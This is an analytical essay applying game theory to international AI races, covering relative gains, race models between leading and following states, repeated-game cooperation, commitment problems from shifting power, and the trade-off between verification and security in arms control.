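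Powell's argument suggests that ψ should differ between AI agreements. A warning about a faulty medical model gives a rival little it could use in a war, so a government can share the warning without worrying much about who benefits more. A limit on training the largest models affects who might acquire a decisive weapon. ψ may also depend on who the rival is. According to *Against racing to AGI*, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. A government that shares this view would mind China's gains more than Britain's, though Grieco expected states to worry somewhat about gaps even with allies.

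### Rivalry and shared danger

Snidal also argued that relative gains matter much less if the original game is not a prisoner's dilemma. Whether this holds for AI depends on the size of the shared danger. In the stag hunt from the RAND example, with a shared cost of 3, T is 4.6 and R is 6. If each state subtracts ψ times its rival's payoff, T becomes 4.6 − 1.4ψ and R becomes 6 − 6ψ. Once ψ passes about 0.30, T exceeds R and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. With a shared cost of 8, this happens only once ψ passes 0.67. A serious danger therefore keeps the game a stag hunt if rivalry is mild, but not if it is intense.

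At ψ = 1 the shared cost drops out, since it harms both states equally and leaves the gap between them unchanged. A state with those preferences would race no matter how great the danger. This is a strange way to value survival, because few governments would accept their own country's destruction just because their rival would be destroyed too. The formula suits wealth and power among surviving states better than a catastrophe that might end them.

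In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu give the security payoff the same form: an economy's own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's. They call ψ the rivalry coefficient and attribute the neglect of safety to ψ being greater than zero.

In this formula, however, a country's own capability counts in full whatever the value of ψ, so it would race even if it ignored its rival. ψ determines only whether both countries would do better by holding back. Suppose each reaches a capability of 10 by racing and 8 by holding back. With ψ at 0.5, each gets a security payoff of 5 if both race and 4 if both hold back, so the game is a deadlock. With ψ at 1.5, the payoffs are −5 and −4, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Catalini, Hui and Wu describe the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, which fits their security payoff only if ψ is above 1 or if governments also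 value the safety that this payoff leaves out.

### A model of unequal rivals

Lieshout argued that differences in capability make states less sensitive to gaps in their gains, and so more likely to cooperate. The model by Roussel and colleagues can be used to examine unequal rivals in an AI race, though it measures inequality by who is likely to win and omits ψ. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed. In it, Roussel and colleagues argue that a prohibition proposed by the Future of Life Institute is feasible, and two of the seven authors hold posts at the institute.

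Two states, a leader and a follower, each choose to pause or race. The capability gap between them combines computing power, research progress and the size of their economies. A larger gap gives the leader a better chance of winning if both make the same choice. The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The harm from losing control falls on both states and is measured relative to the value of a safe win, which is 1. Technological uncertainty determines how much the capability gap and the decision to race affect a state's chance of winning.

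Only a winner that raced can lose control of its system. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15 percent risk, based on surveys whose results vary widely. Median forecasts of the chance of human extinction are often around 5 percent. Between 38 and 51 percent of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes this severe, and earlier surveys reported a 31 percent chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes.

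A state that races while its rival pauses improves its odds of winning. At the lowest level of uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues illustrate, racing multiplies those odds by about 4.5, which raises an even chance to 82 percent. The table applies their formulas to three capability gaps, assuming that level of uncertainty and a winner-take-all race, and shows how bad a loss of control must be for each outcome to occur.

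| | Equal rivals | Moderate lead | Large lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's chance if both make the same choice | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 2.8 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust game | 1.6 to 8.9 | 2.8 to 4.3 | None |
| Leader pauses, follower races | None | None | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 4.3 | Above 3.6 |

When the harm from losing control of AI is low, both states race. Roussel and colleagues call this preemption, because each state fears being overtaken more than it fears catastrophe. When the harm is great enough, the game is Harmony and both pause. Between these extremes, equal rivals face a trust game, or stag hunt.

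The fourth outcome, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion, requires a large lead. A leader with an 88 percent chance of winning when both race would still have a 62 percent chance if it paused alone. Its pause would cut the overall risk of catastrophe from 15 percent to just under 6 percent, since a catastrophe could then happen only if the follower won. The follower would race because that would raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. If the cost of lost control rose above 3.6, the follower would pause too.

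A moderate lead can make agreement harder than it is between equals. In the table, mutual racing occurs over a wider range of costs when one state has a moderate lead than when the rivals are equal, although Roussel and colleagues say it dominates when states are nearly level. At a cost of 2, equal rivals face a trust game, but a moderate leader and its follower both race. The follower is the obstacle to a pause, because it would have only a 27 percent chance of winning if both states paused and could raise that to 62 percent by racing while the leader paused.

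### The assumptions behind the four outcomes

The model's most important assumption is that a state that pauses can still win. If both states pause, one of them eventually builds a superintelligence it can control, so what the model calls a moratorium is closer to slow, perfectly safe development than to a ban. If a moratorium instead left both states without superintelligence, at a payoff of 0, and a lone racer was sure to build it, equal rivals would keep to the moratorium only if the harm from losing control exceeded 5.7, compared with 1.6 in the published model. Without this assumption, the model also has no subversion, because a leader that paused would concede the race.

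The 15 percent figure affects the results in two ways, because the formulas use it for both the danger of racing and the speed that racing adds. If it were 5 percent, the cost at which equal rivals could sustain a mutual pause would rise from 1.6 to 2.9, while the cost at which they would pause without needing to trust each other would fall from 8.9 to 5.2. A lower risk weakens the case for caution, but in this model it also means a smaller advantage from racing.

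Greater technological uncertainty makes pausing easier. If it doubles, racing only about doubles a state's odds of winning, and the thresholds for equal rivals fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2. Someone always wins in Roussel and colleagues' formulas, so the uncertainty variable measures how much luck determines the winner, although they describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible.

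The winner's advantage matters most in deciding whether a lead is worth having. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another race model, puts the follower's share close to zero, while *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) lets each rival keep a share of control after a contested race. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two equal rivals could both sustain a pause if the loser got more than about 61 percent of what the winner did, even if catastrophe were no worse than getting nothing. So if governments have overestimated what first place is worth, they may have more room for agreement than they think.

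### Whether a lead would be decisive

Supporters of racing usually assume that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as enough superiority to dominate the world completely. As *Against racing to AGI* reconstructs their case, AGI would automate most or all labour, and large numbers of AI systems working together would greatly speed up research. The resulting economic and technological superiority would become military superiority. A feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, known as an intelligence explosion, would make even a short lead valuable. A six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

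In the paper, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether arriving first would be enough for a state to dominate its rivals. They point out that AI may improve through a long series of steps, none of which would let a state dominate a rival one step behind. Domination might require, for example, reaching level 30 while the rival was still at level 15. In that case, a state that lost the race could still recover, and several losing states together might be too strong for the winner to dominate. Dung also co-wrote the Roussel preprint, so the two papers are not fully independent.

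Military power also depends on things that software cannot supply quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who drew on the history of earlier general-purpose technologies to argue in 2023 that countries were unlikely to turn advances in AI into military dominance quickly. On this view, strength depends largely on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones, and slow progress in robotics limits how fast AI could help build them. The strongest reply is that a sufficiently capable system might neutralise a rival's nuclear deterrent without large numbers of conventional weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this possibility but think it would take a very substantial lead in AI.

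Catching up may also be easier than moving ahead. Each improvement may take the leader more computing power and data than the last. A follower can save effort by distillation, which means training its own model on a better model's answers, often obtained through the service the leader sells to the public. AI systems that discovered more efficient training methods could reverse this advantage, since the leader would get those methods first.

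Theft could close the gap more abruptly. A widely used scale of computer security has five levels, and the highest would withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reported in 2025 that experts generally placed AI companies at levels 2 to 3 and thought they were very unlikely to reach levels 4 or 5 within a few months. A state that stole a model would still need the skill to use and improve it, and enough chips to run it on a large scale. Attacks on data centres, which Katzke and Futerman feared, would also delay the leader.

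These arguments show several ways a lead could disappear, but not how long one would last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum base their case on how a rival could catch up, not on a measured gap between American and Chinese models. Their evidence about China concerns how hard it is trying more than how far it has got. They cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither Chinese rhetoric nor the public evidence on investment showed that China was racing for AGI. They also note that governments invested relatively little in the most advanced systems, that researchers still moved between leading countries, and that many developers released their models for anyone to download. These observations from 2025 count against the idea that a race was inevitable, but a country that is not racing may be close behind or far behind.

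An intelligence explosion is the most serious challenge to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's view, because it could make a lead grow faster than rivals could close it by copying or stealing the technology. They answer that such rapid change would make it easier to lose control of the system, and that nobody has a decisive advantage if nobody controls it. That risk lowers the expected value of winning, but a state that kept control might still have the power to dominate others. A government confident in its own engineers might therefore find the answer unpersuasive.

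Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs also support a weaker conclusion than they draw. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 for racing while its rival holds back (T), 3 if both hold back (R), 2 if both race (P) and 0 for holding back while its rival races (S). They then lower P to 1 because of the risks of racing, and T to 3 because of their doubts about a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer dominant, because T and R are equal. But a state that races still does as well as a careful state if its rival holds back, and better if its rival races, by 1 to 0. Racing is therefore the better choice if there is any chance that the rival will race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the numbers only as rankings, and argue separately that cooperation has benefits of its own. Restraint would become worthwhile only if those benefits, or further doubts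 about the value of a lead, pushed T below R.

### What leaders and followers fear in a freeze

A freeze affects the two sides differently even if both want to avoid catastrophe. The leader may fear that its frozen lead is too small to protect it, especially if the follower can use the pause to copy its methods or stockpile chips. The follower may fear that the freeze would make its inferiority permanent and leave the leader with an advantage to use once the agreement ended. Both fears follow from Powell's argument, since each side worries about what the other could do to it later.

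In the published model of Roussel and colleagues, the follower is harder to persuade to pause than the leader, because a mutual pause preserves the leader's better chance of winning. With the moderate lead in the table, the leader has a 73 percent chance. The leader will keep to a mutual pause if the harm from lost control is above 0.4, but the follower will do so only if it is above 2.8.

If the follower catches up during the pause, the leader becomes the more reluctant of the two. Suppose the pause would give both states equal chances of winning, but a state that broke it at once would race from the present gap. The leader would then keep to the pause only if the cost exceeded 2.1, and the follower if it exceeded 0.3. A pause that only partly closed the gap would be easier for both to accept. If it reduced the leader's chance to about 60 percent, each state would be willing to keep to it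 once the cost exceeded 1.4, provided it was confident enough that the other would too.

When rivals are unequal, negotiators have a reason to care about the exact form of a limit. A freeze at current levels preserves the lead, while a common ceiling on the size of training runs favours the follower, which can grow until it reaches the ceiling. A leader might accept a ceiling if the follower would need years to reach it, and a follower might accept a temporary freeze if a fixed timetable then allowed it to grow.

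The two governments may also disagree about what would happen without an agreement. Suppose the leader has a capability of 10 and the follower 8, and both care about the gap between them. If the leader expects to extend its lead from 2 to 5 by racing, it gives up an expected gain of 3 by accepting a freeze. If the follower expects to draw level, it gives up an expected gain of 2. The expectations cannot both be right, but each government has a reason to refuse, and a freeze must reduce the danger enough to outweigh both losses. If instead the leader feared being caught and the follower feared falling further behind, both would see an advantage in the freeze even without considering the danger.

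Uncertainty about who is ahead could make a moratorium more or less stable. Roussel and colleagues conjecture that it would widen the range of conditions in which a moratorium is stable. That seems plausible if uncertainty makes both governments cautious about their chances. If each government instead assumes it is ahead, both will expect to gain from continuing the race. Better information about the gap would then help by correcting whichever side was too optimistic, though the follower could also learn from it how little time it had left to catch up.

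## Repeated dealings, one-time breakthroughs and broken promises

The states in the earlier examples mostly choose once, but governments deal with each other for years and can respond to what the other side did last time. For example, a state may leave its rival's spy satellites alone because the rival could shoot down its satellites in return. Repetition can make restraint rational even in a prisoner's dilemma, as long as a cheated state can still respond. A decisive breakthrough in AI might take away that ability and give the winner a reason to break its earlier promises.

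### How repetition sustains cooperation

Suppose two states play the prisoner's dilemma from the RAND example every year, with T at 6.6, R at 6 and P at 5. Each follows the grim trigger strategy, showing restraint until either state races and then racing forever. A state that breaks the agreement gains T − R, or 0.6, in the first year. In every later year it gets P instead of R, losing 1.

Whether a state gains from the breach depends on how much it values the future. Let δ (delta) be the weight it gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. A government has a low δ if it is impatient or thinks the relationship may soon end. Keeping the agreement forever is worth R/(1 − δ), and breaking it is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good as breaking it if δ is at least (T − R)/(T − P), which here is 0.6/1.6, or 0.375.

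The threat is believable because racing is each state's best reply once it expects the other to race. But under grim trigger, one false alarm would end cooperation permanently. A milder strategy would punish a breach with one year of racing and then return to restraint. The violator would then lose 1 for only one year, so δ would have to be at least 0.6.

The folk theorem generalises this result. If a game has no known end and the players are patient enough, they can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more on average than it could guarantee for itself. In this example, a state can guarantee itself 5 by always racing. The two states can therefore sustain mutual restraint, but they can also sustain a lopsided treaty that lets State A race one year in four, which gives A an average of 6.15 and B 5.35.

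The theorem does not apply if both states know which round will be the last. In that round they have no future cooperation to protect, so both race. Nothing they do in the second-to-last round can change this, so they race then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### When a breakthrough ends the game

Abraham and colleagues point out that the standard repeated game does not fit AGI, which is a one-time event. In their repeated model, each country chooses a pace in each round. With probability p, AGI does not arrive, both countries collect an interim return from ordinary AI, and they play another round. Otherwise AGI arrives, the countries receive the payoffs of the one-shot game, and the game ends.

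Illustrative numbers show how this affects grim trigger. When AGI arrives, the payoffs are the same as in the yearly game above. In a round without AGI, each country earns 1 if both are cautious and 0.5 if both race. If only one races, it earns 1.2 and the cautious country earns nothing.

The expected number of rounds without AGI is p/(1 − p), so two countries that always restrain can each expect 6 + p/(1 − p). A country that breaks the agreement gets 6.6 if AGI arrives in that round. If AGI does not arrive, it earns 1.2, and then both countries race until the end, which is worth 5 + 0.5p/(1 − p). Restraint is the better choice if

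6 + p/(1 − p) > 6.6(1 − p) + p[6.2 + 0.5p/(1 − p)].

Multiplying both sides by (1 − p) and collecting terms gives 0.9p² − 2p + 0.6 < 0, which holds if p is above about 0.36.

| Chance that AGI arrives in each round | Value of p | Keep the agreement | Break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.20 | 6.25 | 6.55 |
| 64% | 0.36 | 6.56 | 6.56 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 7.00 | 6.65 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 10.00 | 7.88 |

The threshold is close to the earlier 0.375 because the probability that the game continues takes the place of patience. A country can punish a breach only if AGI has not yet arrived. If the interim returns were zero, the condition would be exactly p ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

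Mutual restraint in this example depends on the threat of punishment. Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose one pace for the whole race and never react to each other. With these numbers, such a country would do better to race at every value of p, because racing alone gives it a higher payoff than mutual restraint both before AGI arrives and when it does.

The threshold for p depends heavily on the value of arriving first. When that value is 10, p must exceed only 0.36, so restraint can hold even if AGI has nearly a 64 percent chance of arriving in each round. If the value rises to 20, p must exceed 0.62. If it rises to 100, p must exceed 0.84, and restraint can hold only if the chance of AGI in each round is below about 16 percent.

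The model's assumption about head starts also favors cooperation. A country that races alone has a 70 percent chance of reaching AGI first if AGI arrives in that round, but it loses this advantage as soon as the other country reacts. If the violator instead kept its 70 percent chance for the rest of the race, the threshold in the original example would rise from 0.36 to 0.68. Restraint would then depend entirely on the interim returns, because without them a breach would be worth 6.6 and restraint 6, however far away AGI was.

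Abraham and colleagues keep p fixed but note that it might change as knowledge accumulates. Suppose both governments know that AGI will become imminent in five years, and that p will then fall below the threshold and stay there. Both will race from that point whatever happened before, so the threat of a race can't deter either from breaking the agreement the year before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so the agreement fails from the start. This argument is weaker if neither government knows when the breakthrough will come, and an agreement might then last longer.

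In the most extreme case, a victim can never retaliate. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, though both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Expecting to share the town for a long time does not protect them, because whoever is shot cannot punish the shooter. An AI race resembles this only if the loser is permanently defeated. RAND's model is a better guide if the loser keeps some power to respond.

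### Near and distant breakthroughs

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) reach a similar conclusion in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, using evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy strategies that have done well. In their model, each step towards AI supremacy brings a small benefit, and the first player to complete a fixed number of steps wins a large prize. A safe player loses some payoff at each step by taking precautions. An unsafe player avoids this loss and moves s times as fast, but may suffer a disaster.

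Each player is always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means that it begins safely and then copies its rival's previous move. Spread over 100 steps, a prize of 10,000 is worth 100 per step and easily outweighs the ordinary benefit of 4. Over a million steps, it is worth only 0.01 per step, and the ordinary benefits matter more.

When supremacy is near and the probability of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/s, everyone does better if all are safe than if all are unsafe. But safe strategies spread only if that probability exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). The 3 appears because, when players meet safe and unsafe rivals equally often, an unsafe player that avoids disaster wins three times as much as a safe one. The safe player gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, while the unsafe player gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one.

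If unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are disaster probabilities of 33 and 78 percent. Between them, unsafe play spreads even though everyone would be better off if all played safe. At a disaster probability of 75 percent, 81 percent of the population ends up always playing unsafe. Conditional safety doesn't help, because a player who opens with even one safe step can lose the race. In this model, unlike the RAND model, a head start is permanent.

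Reciprocity works much better when supremacy is distant. At the same disaster probability, unsafe players made up 13 and 20 percent of the population in the two cases that Han and colleagues illustrate. They report that conditional safety succeeds even if monitoring is weak, but in their model weak monitoring means that unsafe players rarely lose their benefits by being found out. A conditionally safe player still knows what its rival did in the previous round, and governments may not know this about their rivals.

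The evolutionary method also suits companies or research teams better than great powers, because it assumes that players can watch many races and copy the winners. Governments may get only one race to superintelligence. The model's comparison of near and distant prizes is more useful than its exact percentages. Han and colleagues conclude from this comparison that announcing that AGI is about to arrive could itself speed up the race and reduce safety.

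### Promises that a shift in power would void

Repetition fails in these models because a violator may win before anyone can punish it. Cooperation can also fail because of a commitment problem, even when nobody has cheated and both sides understand each other perfectly. Suppose one state is about to become much stronger than the other. It would like to promise not to exploit its new strength, and the other would like to accept, but nothing will hold it to its word once it has the power to demand more. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

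Fearon stresses that the declining state may simply fear the peace it will have to accept, even if it does not fear a later attack. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was not going to invade the United States, but control of Gulf oil would have given it a great deal of bargaining power. Fearon argues that the war was meant to keep Iraq from gaining that power.

A forum essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies the argument to superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it. The leading state might sincerely offer to share the benefits and respect its rival's independence, but the rival has to consider what a future government of that state will do when nobody can resist it. Inspections would not solve this problem, because they could only confirm that the leader was keeping its promises at the time.

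Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for such a breakdown. Two states divide a stream of benefits with a total value of V, and each can use force to secure a certain amount for itself, though fighting destroys some of the total. Call these amounts M₁ for the rising state and M₂ for the declining one. Peace breaks down if

δM₁(next) − M₁(now) > V − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)].

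The left side is how far power will shift in one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, the value that peace preserves and that the two states can divide.

Suppose everything at stake is worth 100, of which 10 comes this year and the rest later, so δ is 0.9. War would destroy a fifth of the total, leaving 80. The rising state has a 40 percent chance of winning a war today, so war is worth 32 to it and 48 to its rival. To keep the peace, the rising state must offer its rival at least 48. It can hand over all of this year's 10, but its promises about later years are credible only if they leave the rising state at least what it could then take by force.

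| Rising state's chance of winning next year | Most it can credibly offer now | Value to its rival of fighting now | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56.8 | 48 | Peace is possible |
| 72% | 48.2 | 48 | Peace is barely possible |
| 90% | 35.2 | 48 | War |

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the rising state's chance climbed from 40 to 90 percent in ten yearly steps of 5 points, no step would meet Powell's condition. The rival would lose just as much power in the end, but it would never lose enough in a single year to make war worthwhile.

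Patience, which helps sustain cooperation under grim trigger, makes it harder here, because a state that cares more about the distant future has more to fear from a permanent change in power. If the states were less patient, so that half of the total value came before the shift in power instead of a tenth, the rising state could offer 64 in the 90 percent case and avoid war. Tingley likewise found that when bargaining strength is going to shift, war becomes more likely as the chance of continued dealings between the actors rises.

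Powell also considers a disputed territory that makes its owner stronger. If each small concession shifts power only slightly, the states never fight. But if one piece of land, such as a mountain pass, causes a sudden jump in military strength, they may fight over it. The AI equivalent would be a capability that suddenly let a state disarm its rival's nuclear forces. An agreement could survive many small advances and still collapse as one side approached that capability.

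An advantage from moving first creates the same problem, because a state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike first. In Powell's model, when war destroys a fifth of the value at stake, no settlement is stable if a state's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher when it attacks first than when it is attacked first. Fearon doubts that leaders often face such an extreme case. He argues that even in July 1914, leaders did not reason that some state would always want to attack whatever the diplomats agreed. He thinks first-strike advantages more often raise the risk of war by leaving fewer settlements that both sides would keep.

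One way to avoid war, in Fearon's account, is for the rising state to give away or limit some of its new strength in advance. In the example, a state that expected a 90 percent chance next year could accept limits that kept it at 60 percent. It could then concede 48 in exchange for peace and keep 52, instead of the 32 it expects from war. The state would have to be unable to remove the limits quickly, or they would be no more credible than a promise.

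In theory and in history, the declining side does not necessarily act as soon as it sees the danger. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models a state that cannot clearly observe a rival's nuclear programme. Unless the two reach a deal, the state attacks only once the bomb seems imminent. It may wait too long, or attack a programme that was further behind than it thought. A government watching a rival's AI laboratories could make the same mistakes.

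Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the theory does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. This matters for AI because a state that destroyed its rival's data centres might face the same shift in power once the rival rebuilt them. Racing might look like a better answer, because a state that expects to fall behind could break an agreement and try to reach the breakthrough first. If it succeeded, it would no longer need its rival's promises. A commitment problem can therefore produce a race even if neither side wants a war.

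### Bargaining over the terms

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that states have to choose an agreement before they can enforce one, and that asking whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or some other simple game misses this part of the problem. The choice is harder because, by the folk theorem, many different treaties can be self-enforcing. In the earlier example, each state would prefer the treaty that let it race one year in four, although both would be better off under either treaty than in a permanent race.

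States settle such disputes through offers and counteroffers, or by holding out until the other side gives way. Neither side knows the least the other would accept, and both have a reason to bluff. If they expect the agreement to last, holding out becomes more attractive because the winner gets better terms for longer. Fearon concludes that when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, agreements are easier to enforce but can be harder to reach. He thinks this explains the arms competition of the early Cold War better than theories that consider only enforcement.

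Suppose a state is offered a treaty worth 4 a year to it. By refusing for one year, it loses 4 but has a 30 percent chance of getting terms worth 6 a year afterward. If the treaty would last five years, holding out brings an expected gain of 2.4, which is less than the 4 it loses. If it would last ten years, the expected gain is 5.4, so the state holds out. Its rival may make the same calculation, and then neither gets anything that year.

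This could make an agreement hard to time in an AI race. While a breakthrough still seems distant, governments could enforce an agreement but have a reason to haggle over the size of a cap or the date of a freeze. As it comes closer, they have less to gain from better terms, but the threat that would hold them to the agreement also weakens. Delay also changes the bargain. A leader whose rival is catching up has a reason to settle early, before the rival's demands increase, while a leader that is pulling away has a reason to wait.

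Fearon's argument does not rule out agreement, since delay harms both sides. The harm is greater if they keep racing dangerously while they negotiate, which should push them to settle quickly. But a government may accept a dangerous year of holding out for better terms because it expects to benefit from them for many years.

### Whether breakout is too easy

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his series Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner claims that arms control would not last because breakout would be too easy. He expects each government to be tempted to race ahead with an intelligence explosion and to fear that the other is about to do the same.

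In the models' terms, he expects T to be so far above R that a breach is worthwhile even if punishment is fairly likely. He also expects the breakthrough to come soon after the breach, which leaves little chance of punishment. He expects the loser to be helpless, so it has no reason to believe any promise the winner makes. If he is right on all three points, repeated dealings will not sustain the agreement.

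But he says the claim applies in a tight race, and at least during the early phase around superintelligence. He thinks a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as American technology was against Iraq in 1991, but that a lead of a few months would be decisive only if there were a rapid intelligence explosion. Without one, a state that gained three months by cheating would provoke its rival without being able to defeat it.

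Gradual progress therefore weakens his argument. If a violator has to pass through many stages before it can dominate anyone, its rival can respond at each stage, and the violator loses the benefits of cooperation while it is still vulnerable. In Powell's model, spreading the same change in power over ten years is enough to remove the reason for war. But gradual progress protects the rival only if it notices the breach and can catch up. If a head start lasts, as in Han and colleagues' model, the first step can decide the race even when many steps remain.

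The argument is also weaker if the winner gains only a partial lead. Suppose arriving first is worth 50, arriving second is worth 2, and the RAND example's other numbers are unchanged. If we ignore interim returns, restraint requires p to be at least 0.90. If the loser could recover or adopt the technology, so that arriving second was worth 40, p would need to be only 0.5. If arriving second was worth 46, the shared danger would outweigh the gain from racing. The states would then be in a stag hunt, where restraint is stable without any punishment if each trusts the other.

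Governments could also divide an agreement into reversible stages. If cheating on a full cap on AI development would bring a one-time gain of 0.6, cheating on the first of ten equal stages would bring only 0.06 and put the other nine at risk. A cheated state could also withdraw before giving up much. The final stage would still need to bring continuing benefits, or both sides would have a reason to cheat when they reached it.

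A data centre that has been switched off is easy to restart. This protects a state if its rival cheats, but it also makes it easy for that state to cheat. Dismantling the chips would slow a breakout, but a state that dismantled its own chips while its rival hid some would be very vulnerable. Reversible steps therefore weaken Aschenbrenner's argument only if the state that complied can restart about as quickly as the violator and the violator's head start is small.

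Beliefs about instability can also make it worse. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critical essay, argues that Aschenbrenner's account helps create the dangerous world he claims to describe. This is quite possible in a stag hunt, where a government convinced that its rival will break out has good reason to race first. But in a prisoner's dilemma close to the breakthrough, the incentive to race exists regardless of what anyone writes.

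Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States and its allies build a healthy lead, use part of it to slow down for safety, and offer other countries the peaceful benefits in return for accepting their rules. He compares this to how the United States promoted nuclear non-proliferation. A long lead would give the leader time to be careful. But the United States and its allies would be promising how they will behave once nobody can challenge them. China would have the same reason to doubt that promise as any declining state in Powell's model, and the most reason to act before the lead became decisive.

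## What inspection must show and what it gives away

A government that doubts its rival's promises can ask for verification, which means collecting and assessing evidence that a party is keeping an agreement. For AI, that could involve counting chips, metering electricity or repeating parts of a training run. A state that meant to comply would have little reason to refuse verification unless it also revealed other information. An inspector who checks a data centre for forbidden work may also learn how its owner trains models, or where an attack would do the most damage.

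### Two requirements that can conflict

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states spend so much on weapons (about 2.2 percent of world output in 2016) when they could negotiate the same outcome and save the money. The usual answer is that each state fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman argue that this doesn't explain enough, because a state can remove that fear by letting its rival inspect its weapons, and states rarely do so.

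In one model, one state can arm and the other watches. In each period, the watching state either offers a settlement of their disputes or takes costly action, such as imposing sanctions, attacking or arming itself. The arming state decides whether to admit monitors and whether to invest in weapons. The investment may fail, and the watching state may not notice that it was made. Under an arms control deal, the watching state makes better offers as long as it detects no cheating. Monitors make detection more likely, but admitting them may also improve the watching state's prospects in a conflict. The results are similar when both states can arm.

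A deal therefore has to meet two requirements. Detection must be likely enough that cheating is not worth the risk (the transparency requirement), and monitoring must not reveal so much that the watching state would rather attack or race than keep the deal (the security requirement).

A simplified example shows how inspections that deter cheating can also make conflict more attractive. Suppose a state gains 3 if it cheats undetected and loses 2 if it is caught. It will comply once the chance of detection reaches 60 percent. The inspecting state values the deal at 5 and, without any information from inspections, would value a conflict at 3. More access raises the value of conflict, and once that value passes 5, the inspecting state will break the deal itself.

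| Gain from undetected cheating | What full access adds to the value of conflict | Detection needed | Most detection that is safe to allow | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 60% | 80% | Yes |
| 3 | 5 | 60% | 40% | No |
| 18 | 2.5 | 90% | 80% | No |
| 18 | 1 | 90% | 100% | Yes |

The last row illustrates Coe and Vaynman's result that a deal is possible, however tempting it is to cheat, if monitoring gives away nothing of military value. With perfect monitoring, the watching state would see a breach at once and could respond as it would have without a deal. For AI, this holds only if the agreement has not slowed the response, for example by requiring the watching state to dismantle its own chips.

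Sometimes spies and satellites detect enough by themselves. States can then sign an agreement without inspections, and the trade-off does not arise.

A government that bars foreigners from its AI laboratories may have no forbidden project to hide. In the online appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman show that, under their theory, a state without a deal would keep monitors out even if everyone knew it was arming, because openness would weaken it in a conflict.

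The model leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman think a modest rate would change little, but a high one would make deals harder to sustain, because a state that complied might be punished anyway. This could matter a good deal for AI if ordinary commercial work often resembles a forbidden training run.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Iraq suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet the United States invaded in 2003, largely to end them. Iraq had concealed so much in the past that American intelligence alone could not reassure Washington. Inspectors could have done so, but they most needed to see the sites that protected Saddam Hussein. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that concealed the programmes also ran his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was helping his domestic opponents.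 On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether admitting inspectors would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspections as a sign that it had weapons to hide.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off there would have been no war. That is hard to establish, because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and complete openness might not have saved Saddam if Washington wanted him gone for other reasons. The evidence is stronger for their narrower claim that fear for the regime, rather than hidden weapons, explains much of Iraq's resistance to inspection.

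Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one without inspections. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and conscription gave countries a reserve of trained men. Allied supervision of Germany after 1919 had shown that inspectors could monitor such forces. Britain refused similar supervision because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. If France had learned this, it would have had less reason to rely on Britain's guarantee against a German attack. The United States worried that Japan would learn too much from inspections about the defences of the Philippines.

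The clearest success was in the 1980s negotiations over intermediate-range missiles. Their mobile launchers could evade satellites, so the two sides needed inspections. The American proposal of 1980–83 would have let inspectors go almost anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union rejected it, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept it either. The 1987 treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. At one Soviet factory, a sensor checked whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet political leaders had also changed their minds about the risk of inspections after concluding that the military was mostly protecting itself from embarrassment.

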